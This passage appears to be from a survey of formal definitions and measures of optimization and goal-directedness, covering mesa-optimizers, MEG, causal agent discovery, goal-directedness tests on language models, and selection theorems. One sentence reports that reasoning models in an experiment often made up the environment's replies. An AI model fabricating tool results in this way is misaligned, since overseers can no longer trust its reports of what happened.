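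All four definitions count the chess program as an optimizer. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had to optimize each game separately, although its programmers did their work only once. Hubinger and colleagues cite game programs that search a tree of moves as examples of optimizers.

The table plays the same moves but doesn't search. Hubinger and colleagues write that a model that stores a separate output for every input "will never be a mesa-optimizer", their term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Under Flint's definition, whether the table counts as an optimizer depends on whether it is complete. If it covered only positions from past games, moving a pawn could produce a position with no entry.

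### Which definitions are related

The last two rows of the comparison show that no definition based only on moves and results can agree with the search-based one. The program and the table make the same moves in every position, so any such definition must classify them alike, but the search-based definition classifies them differently. The 1930s definitions of computability did not have this problem because they classify functions, and a table and a calculation that give the same values define the same function.

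Flint's definition and Wentworth's are more closely related, because in an idealized case any system that meets Flint's conditions also optimizes in Wentworth's sense. Suppose that there are finitely many states and that a system always ends up in a target set T. Choose a model that gives every state in T the same probability and every other state a lower one. If the system starts outside T, the description of its state is shorter when it arrives. If it starts inside T, the description is already as short as it can be.

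The converse is false. Imagine a machine with 1,024 states that leaves the worst state for one of the others whenever it is there, and otherwise stays put. If the worst state has utility 0 and the others have utility 1, the machine shortens its description from about 11 bits to about 10 when it leaves the worst state. But its target set contains 1,023 of the 1,024 states, which is hardly small. The only difference is the requirement of a small target. (By Yudkowsky's measure, avoiding the worst state is worth about 0.001 bits.)

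A small target also connects Flint's definition to Yudkowsky's. If the target is the 4 highest-ranked of 1,024 equally likely states, reaching it scores at least 8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a report on unfinished work by four researchers, calls the two definitions "roughly equivalent (under certain assumptions)". It begins a proof by assigning probabilities to a system's possible histories, so that a small target can mean an unlikely one. But a lucky draw from a hat can also score 8 bits, even though nothing makes that result likely to recur, so a high score alone doesn't imply an optimizing system.

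The four researchers also noticed a puzzle about which probabilities to use. Once we know that the thermostat is working, we might give a 95% chance to a temperature between 19°C and 21°C. Reaching that range then counts as only 0.07 bits, so the better we understand an optimizer, the less it seems to achieve. One reply is to use the probabilities that would hold if the optimizer were absent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does something similar, by comparing results with what we would expect if we took no action or some default action. This works for a thermostat, which we can unplug, but less well for a ball or a tree, because neither has a separate part we could remove while leaving the rest unchanged.

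*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) defines a mesa-optimizer as something close to an ideal "agentic" function, which combines curiosity with the ability to control one's surroundings. Kapelko measures closeness by comparing rewards that would lead to the same behaviour. His definition replaces the requirement of internal search, but he doesn't prove that both definitions apply to the same models, and he acknowledges that the formal basis for his own is weak.

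Bits and search are better understood as answers to different questions. The number of bits tells us how much selection went into a result, and the search-based definition tells us where the selection happened. Hubinger and colleagues use both in a simple model of training. Suppose that training supplies P bits of optimization, which it must divide among N situations that each call for a different policy. It can also spend f(x) of those bits on producing a model that adds x bits of its own by searching in each situation. Each situation then receives

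(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

For example, let P be 1,000, and suppose that a model that adds 20 bits by searching costs 400:

| Number of situations | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000/10 = 100 bits | 600/10 + 20 = 80 bits |
| 100 | 1,000/100 = 10 bits | 600/100 + 20 = 26 bits |

With these numbers, search is the better choice once there are more than 20 situations. The model makes many simplifications, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it suggests why a program for noughts and crosses can rely on fixed rules while the best chess programs search. Many systems do some of both. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* distinguishes direct optimization, which works out the best option afresh each time, from amortized optimization, which reuses earlier work, and recommends treating them as two ends of a spectrum.

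## Measures of goal-directedness

If searching and following stored rules are two ends of a spectrum, it may be more useful to ask how far a goal explains a system's behaviour than whether the system is an optimizer. Several researchers have tried to quantify this. Their measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders, and some critics doubt that there is anything objective to measure.

### Predicting a noisy pursuer

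*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may treat a system as having goals when this helps us predict it. Suppose a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese at one end, which is equally likely to be the left or the right. We could predict which way the mouse moves by tossing a coin, or by using a model of a mouse that wants cheese but makes mistakes. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the second prediction is than the first.

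The model chooses each action a with a probability proportional to e^(βu(a)), where u(a) is the action's expected utility. The number β sets how reliably the model pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. Of all the policies with a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single choice among n options,

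MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n),

where p(a) is the probability that the model gives to the action the mouse actually takes.

Take a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and let cheese be worth 1 and no cheese −1. The best β is the one that makes the model succeed equally often. With β = ln 2, the two weights are e^β = 2 and e^(−β) = ½, so the model moves towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. The score is

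0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues give 0.19 for the same mouse because they use natural logarithms, and 0.19/0.69 is 0.28.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| always | 1 |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| never | 1 |

The last row is correct because β can be negative, and a model that avoids cheese predicts this mouse perfectly. MEG therefore measures how unlikely it is that the mouse gets or avoids cheese by accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can make scores negative when the mouse does worse than chance.

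The bits add up when a system makes many choices. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff as gusts of wind push it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy each time, first with the true reward function and then with the one that a neural network found to fit the policy best.

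| Squares in the goal | Score with the true reward | Score with the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of trying, and the scores in the first column mostly fall as the goal grows. The scores in the second column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its behavior better than a reward for the whole goal. The first row also shows a limit of the search, because the network settled on a reward that scored lower than the true one, although the search covered the true reward at least approximately. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness.

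In another test, the agent followed the best policy but acted at random a tenth of the time. It scored only 2.4 with the true reward, probably because the model makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to step towards the cliff as to make a harmless detour. So the score depends on the kind of noise we expect from a goal-directed system, as well as on the goal.

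The score also depends on which variables the utility function may include. If it may include the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the top score, which is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by including only results, such as positions on the grid. They add that scoring a language model by the text it writes would tell us little, since the text is its action.

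### Simple goals and sampled goals

We can also answer the triviality objection by penalizing complicated goals. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of this kind. In outline, a utility function u gets credit for explaining a policy if few random policies would do as well by u, and loses credit for each bit it takes to write u down:

log₂(1 / chance that a random policy does at least as well) − K(u).

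The first term works like Yudkowsky's bits of optimization. Suppose a mouse makes ten left-or-right turns in a maze, so there are 1,024 possible routes, only one of which leads to the cheese. A mouse that takes this route scores 10 bits. If "reach the cheese" takes 4 bits to write down, 6 remain. A utility function made up to reward some arbitrary route also scores 10 bits, but for most routes, specifying the route takes about 10 bits, so nothing remains. Under MEG, by contrast, a goal that takes a million bits to describe can give a top score as long as it mentions only permitted variables. Kosoy's penalty also has a drawback, because K depends on the choice of universal machine, as it does for AIXI.

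Xu and Rivera describe their own measure as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's. They imagine two ways of drawing a policy at random. One draws directly from all policies, while the other first draws a reward function and then takes a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

(chance of drawing it through a reward function) / (chance of drawing it directly).

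The robot that can stay or move in each of three rooms in a circle has eight policies, so each has a 1/8 chance of being drawn directly. If we instead draw a reward function by placing a reward in one room at random, only three policies can result, each with a 1/3 chance. Moving to room A and staying there then scores (1/3)/(1/8), or about 2.7, and always moving scores 0.

Larger environments have too many policies to count, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with their classifier for telling optimal policies from random ones. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p). For our robot p would be 8/11, which gives 2.7 again. They favour sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, because a policy must account for consequences many steps ahead to pursue a distant reward. This preference has part of the effect of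 Kosoy's penalty, though a sparse function isn't always simple.

### Changing what actions do

All three measures are based on what a system does in the world as it is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock can be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent.

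Their main example is a mouse on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. We can now change either the cheese or the ice:

| | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
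| Original world | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that learns of either change and switches to the left passes the test. In a further experiment, we could give the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. If it still responds, it wants to be in a particular place.

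Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to label each variable in a causal model as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under assumptions including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can make every change in a way the agent can learn about. Real systems meet these assumptions only roughly.

This definition and MEG disagree about a wheeled toy with a fixed circuit that turns it towards cheese. It reaches the cheese every time, so it scores 1 bit, the maximum. Now swap the wires to its wheels, so that steering left takes it right. A living mouse would soon learn to compensate, but the toy keeps steering towards the cheese and rolling away from it. By the causal definition it isn't an agent. (MEG would still give it 1 bit after the swap, because it now avoids the cheese perfectly.)

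The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The policy stops adapting once training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the agent is the policy together with its training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different world. A thermostat likewise becomes an agent if we include its designers, who would have wired it differently if the heater cooled the room. This is a reasonable way to explain where the goal came from, but we may also want to know how the policy will behave after training.

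The disagreement can also go the other way. A clumsy mouse that heads for the cheese 55% of the time and adapts whenever we change the ice is an agent by the causal definition but scores less than 0.01 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the causal definition, criticize it for giving only a yes-or-no answer. They also object that someone has to decide in advance which variables count as mechanisms, such as the slipperiness of the ice, and which as ordinary events. They show that the same causal structure can contain an agent or not, depending on how its variables are labelled. They concede, however, that MEG can change with circumstances. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores. Testing a system in altered worlds better distinguishes a goal from behaviour that happens to match it.

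### Tests on language models

A system can fail at a task because it doesn't try or because it isn't able to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within the system's capabilities − random performance).

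A system scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, however modest. Suppose two systems each pick the taller of two blocks correctly 80% of the time. One has eyesight too poor to do better, while the other could always be right but doesn't look carefully.

| | MEG, given the true heights | Everitt and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Poor eyesight, full effort | 0.28 bits | (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1 |
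| Good eyesight, little effort | 0.28 bits | (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 |

To apply the formula, they had to find out what each model could do, so they broke tasks into parts and tested each part separately. They then simulated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests. The tasks used three, four or five imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. For a 10 cm block, the error would be 1 cm, and averaging 25 readings would reduce it to 0.2 cm.

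The second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, given each block's exact height. In the third task, the model also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction. The fourth task combined all of this with noisy measurement. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and each part, for each number of blocks, and used 10,000 simulations to estimate the best performance within a model's capabilities.

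Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, larger than any block could be.

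Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and the uncertainty was too large to be sure they fell short. GPT-4 and GPT-4o carried out building instructions almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash in a system prompt to "really go for it" improved its results in the two-block task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not close the gap.

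The consistent order is some evidence that the scores reflect a lasting property of each model. But the method assumes that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones. A model that used the same limited share of its ability on both would score 1, because the method would mistake the unused ability on the small tasks for lack of ability. The experiments date from March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering, since these often made up the environment's replies. The best scores were already near the maximum, so tasks this simple can hardly distinguish stronger models.

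A model may also fail because it is mistaken about its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to navigate square grids to a goal with the whole map in view. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

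Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up 17% of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys are worth having in games. An observer who knew only the goal in the prompt would have predicted these moves badly.

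To find out how the model represented the map, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the map the probe recovered, which suggests that many of the failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

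The figure needs some caution. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong map will agree with some wrong moves by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the recovered maps less well than the true maps in nearly every condition. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes a move more likely to count as right.

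We also don't know whether the model uses the information the probe found. Changing the internal activity at a single layer, in the places where the probe could read the map, did not change the model's behavior. Changes had an effect only when they were made across all layers at once, and only at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the answer.

Xu and Rivera also tried to measure goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (word-piece) of the answer and others on only one, as a rough equivalent of dense and sparse rewards. A classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds by their internal activity also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies with feedback on ten tokens between the two. The amount of feedback therefore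 leaves a detectable trace, but calling that trace goal-directedness assumes that sparse feedback makes a language model more goal-directed.

### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score measures only how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it. They support this with several problem cases for MEG. In one there is no cheese, in another a stone that can't move replaces the mouse, and in a third the cheese is replaced by a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. In each case random behaviour is as good as any other, and they worry that the mouse or stone might therefore count as goal-directed.

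The formula gives 0 in all three cases. If every policy has the same expected utility, then every β yields the same model, which chooses at random and so can't predict better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MacDermott and colleagues have a theorem that may deal with the stone. They reply in a footnote that 0 is then also the highest score possible, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true but harmless, because a score of 0 means that none of the behaviour is goal-directed.

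Their objection about the detail of goals is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger, and a tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour. If all the cheese in our experiments is yellow, "reach the cheese" and "reach something yellow" predict the same moves and get the same score. Experiments can settle some of these questions, for example by offering the mouse yellow soap. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores it. But some finer distinction always remains untested, so we can at best narrow down the possible goals.

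They also consider two mice that want the same cheese. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes the measure hard to use outside small examples, but not subjective, because a quantity can have a definite value that nobody can work out.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against methods that look inside a system, on the grounds that different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to identify the task from a network's weights. The probe did no better than guessing, though they admit that their choice of probe might explain the failure. It also used the networks' fixed weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues probed a model's activity while it was running and did much better than chance. The result casts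 doubt on one way of looking for goals, but it falls well short of showing that goals leave no internal trace.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. But they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many interacting agents.

### Comparing scores across frames

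Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general argument. They divide agency into four parts and claim that we can't judge any of them without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

- Boundary. A person may use a stick to feel the way ahead, and we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Source of action. Whether a system causes its own behaviour depends on which variables we put in our causal model.
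- Goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can count as having the goal of setting it to 20°C, so we need some principle for excluding empty goals.
- Adaptation. A policy that gives a fixed response to each input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if we require it to change its responses.

Together these choices make up a reference frame. The measures above illustrate the argument. The thermostat becomes an agent when we move the boundary to include its designers, and Kenton and colleagues say that what they discover depends on the choice of variables.

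A quantity that depends on a frame can still be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and everyone who measures speed relative to the same frame gets the same answer. Similarly, everyone who applies MEG to the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.28 bits if they use the same options, utility function and noise model. Researchers who state their frame can objectively compare two systems within it. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but suggest that we might choose between frames by how well they let us predict or explain behaviour.

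Speeds have the further advantage that a rule converts one into another. If we know how fast the train is going, we can work out one of the passenger's speeds from the other without knowing anything else about the passenger. Scores for goal-directedness have no such general rule. Suppose the robot in the circle of three rooms starts in a random room and makes ten decisions. We can apply MEG with utility functions that give each room a fixed reward, or with ones that depend only on how often the robot moves.

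| Policy | Bits, with rewards for rooms | Bits, with rewards for moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0 | 10 |
| Move to room A and stay there | 10 | 5.3 |

A robot that always moves spends equal time in every room, just as a randomly acting robot does on average, so rewards for being in particular rooms don't help predict its behavior. A reward for moving predicts it perfectly. The other robot seeks out room A perfectly. It moves only once on average, so a penalty for moving also predicts its behavior fairly well. The two frames rank the robots in opposite orders, so no order-preserving rule can convert one column into the other. By the standard for graded notions, the two versions of MEG therefore do not converge.

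MacDermott and colleagues prove two theorems about how MEG behaves under some changes of frame. First, MEG stays the same if we change the unit or the zero point of the utility function. Second, if a system can affect a later result only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier result is at least as high as its score for the later one. A mouse that can influence next week's food supply only through where it stores grain today must be at least as goal-directed about the grain as about the food supply. But the second theorem gives only a lower limit on the earlier score, so we can't use it to determine whether two mice will keep their ranking when we switch from next week's food to today's grain.

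A full translation rule would have to match each system and each possible goal in one frame with a counterpart in the other, and preserve which of any two systems scores higher. The example of the two robots shows that no rule could do this for every pair of frames, so someone would also have to say which frames are acceptable. Computability theory can ignore differences between codings because it accepts only codings that a machine can translate into one another. Abel and colleagues leave the exact definition of a frame, and the principles for choosing one, to future work.

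## Theorems that link agents to beliefs and world models

Researchers measure goal-directedness by choosing a frame and then scoring a system within it. Another approach is to prove that any system that performs well enough must have certain parts, such as beliefs or a model of its surroundings. John Wentworth calls these results selection theorems, because they describe what evolution, training or a designer will produce when selecting systems for performance.

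Computer scientists have similar results about sorting. Three cards can be in six orders, but two comparisons have only four possible combinations of results, so any method that sorts cards by comparing pairs sometimes needs a third comparison. The proof works for every such method, including those nobody has invented. A selection theorem for agents would likewise hold whatever the agent is made of. If good performance required some structure, and that structure guaranteed good performance, we would have an equivalence like those of 1936.

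### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their setting, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. Regulation is good if the outcomes have low entropy, which is the average number of bits per outcome that the best code needs. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a controller can either heat a room or do nothing:

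| | Heat | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20°C | 12°C |
| Mild day | 28°C | 20°C |

A controller that heats the room on every cold day and no others keeps it at 20°C, so the entropy is 0. If it heats on only half of the cold days, the room is at 20°C three quarters of the time and at 12°C the rest, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. In general, a regulator that responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes, can lower the entropy by always choosing one of them. If both responses lead to the same outcome, switching between them adds needless complexity. So a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" gives exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to responses as a model.

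The proof covers only regulators without needless complexity, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), even though the title refers to every good regulator. The mapping can also contain no information. In a deep cellar that stays at 12°C all year, for example, the best and simplest controller does nothing every day, so its "model" treats all weather alike.

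The converse is false. A controller that heats on mild days and does nothing on cold ones also gives exactly one response to each state, but the room swings between 12°C and 28°C.

In 2021 Wentworth repaired the theorem by giving the regulator incomplete evidence and many possible tasks. The regulator has to store a summary of the evidence before it learns which task it faces. For example, a clerk reads a barometer and leaves a note for a trader, and someone then offers the trader a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the price is always 50 cents, the clerk only needs to write whether to buy. If the price can be anything up to $1, the note must convey the chance of rain, because for any two different chances, there is a price between them at which the trader should buy given the higher chance but not the lower.

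A regulator that makes the best choice in a rich enough range of tasks must therefore store the probabilities of the hidden states. A record of those probabilities is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. The converse also holds, because a trader who knows the chance of rain can make the best decision at any price. But the argument requires perfect decisions, and a regulator with only one task can still succeed with a one-word note.

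### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. Virgo and colleagues extend a good regulator theorem to such systems by changing the definition of "model". Under their definition, a system has a model if an observer can consistently interpret it as holding beliefs and updating them.

The agent has internal states, each of which determines an action. Its next state depends on its present one and on what it senses. The environment also changes by a fixed rule. An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty part, called a regulating set, that agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

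Take a thermostat in a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat receives the signal "cold" at 19°C or below, "warm" at 21°C or above, and "neither" in between. It switches on at "cold", off at "warm", and otherwise stays as it is. If we start at 19°C with the heater on, the states repeat in a cycle:

(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19)

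If the goal is to stay between 19°C and 21°C, these four combinations are a regulating set. To find the thermostat's beliefs, we collect the temperatures that occur with each of its states. While it is on, we can interpret it as believing that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and while it is off, at 20°C or 21°C.

These beliefs change consistently with the evidence. Someone who thinks the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and knows that the heater is on, will expect 20°C or 21°C a minute later. The signal "warm" then leaves only 21°C. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20°C or 21°C", includes the correct temperature but is less precise than the evidence allows. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information in this way, as long as they never exclude a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

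They prove that the agent and environment never leave a set of combinations of their states if and only if the beliefs we read off from that set update consistently in this sense. So an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as having such beliefs and as always believing that its goal is met. The theorem assumes discrete time steps and no randomness. It also covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, though the beliefs are still about its environment.

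This is an equivalence, with a proof in both directions. But its two sides are almost the same statement, because the beliefs are the regulating set, sorted by the agent's state. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the resulting models are trivial. For example, a doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with new evidence. They offer no measure of how trivial a model is, so their theorem doesn't distinguish the two. The observer also has to choose the goal and the boundary of the agent, which are parts of its frame.

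### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about the real environment rather than one that an observer attributes. Their agent is a policy that accepts goals. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem makes these assumptions:

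- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- There are at least two actions, and their effects have fixed probabilities.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The policy involves no randomness.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then we can calculate an estimate p̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

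|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

To see how, suppose that a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time, and that we don't know this figure. We give the robot an either-or goal:

- turn left first, and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes; or
- turn right first, and then open it more than k times in ten pushes.

The robot can't change how often the door opens. It can only choose the more likely alternative, and we can tell from its first turn which one it has chosen.

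| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

We repeat the query with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note when the robot first turns left. This happens at k = 7, so we estimate p as 7/10. (The estimate is exactly right only by luck, since a door that opens 72% of the time would give the same answer.)

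A less competent robot yields a less exact estimate. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative if that is at least half as likely as the better one. This allows either turn at k = 6 and k = 7, so the first left turn may come at k = 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate may be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the first turn adds another, so ten pushes have depth 21. For our door, the theorem limits the error as follows:

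| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10 pushes) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 2,001 (1,000 pushes) | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must reveal accurate probabilities if it does so for very deep goals. Its choices may still fail to reveal rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the robot would turn left even at k = 0, and we would estimate p as 0.

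Depth matters because an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not reveal anything about the probabilities. To choose the best action, it only has to know which one is most likely to work, not how likely. If all actions are equally likely to work, its choices are the same whether they work 10% or 90% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for depth 200. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover an existing model. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one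 anyway, a claim supported only by the theorem.

The theorem does not show that the agent uses a model, or even has a separate part that we could call one. A table of the robot's first turns for every goal would contain the same information. Richens and colleagues similarly write that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

A rough converse also holds, since anyone with an accurate model and unlimited computing power can work out a good policy for any goal. But a policy that encodes an accurate model need not be good. A robot that always chose the less likely alternative would turn left up to k = 6 and right from k = 7, and at k = 10 it would pursue an impossible goal, opening the door more than ten times in ten pushes. Its choices would still reveal the door's probability as exactly as the competent robot's do.

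Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes and to random policies. For random policies he requires δ to be less than ½, because a robot can meet the standard for δ = ½ even when we can learn nothing about the door from its first turns. If it tosses a coin for its first turn and then does its best, it succeeds half the time whatever k is, because the two alternatives together cover every possible result. Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent has to master. A query about ten pushes combines 1,024 sequences of results, but he shows that choices between two sequences are enough.

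### Behaviour that is ideal for some goal

Richens and colleagues supply the agent's goals, so they know what those goals are. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what we could infer from behaviour alone. Like MEG, their framework builds on Dennett's intentional stance, the idea of treating a system as having beliefs and goals. They assume that we know how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, but not what it believes or wants.

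We interpret the system by imagining an environment that provides its inputs and sometimes sends a success signal that the system can't see. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment, and it represents the system's goal and its beliefs about its surroundings. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of at least one success in that environment.

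Every system has a permissible interpretation, because all behaviour is equally good in an environment where success is impossible. A stricter condition is that the system's behaviour must be the only optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system meets this condition for some teleo-environment if and only if its behaviour is deterministic.

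Suppose a stone always lies still, in an environment that gives it a ½ chance of success at every step until it moves and no chance afterwards. If it never moves, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it first moves at step 4, it has had only three chances, so its probability of success is 1 − ⅛ = ⅞. Lying still is therefore the only best behaviour, and the same construction works for any deterministic system. Conversely, suppose a mouse tosses a coin to decide between left and right, and this is a best policy. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for left and right, so both must be equally good, and tossing a coin is not the only best policy.

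The stone therefore passes the stricter test and the mouse fails it. McGregor and colleagues call the result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". Any deterministic behaviour is exactly what an ideal agent with suitable beliefs and goals would do, so no special feature of such behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems. An earlier proposal starts from given classes of agents and non-agents and tries to tell them apart by their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this is possible even in principle.

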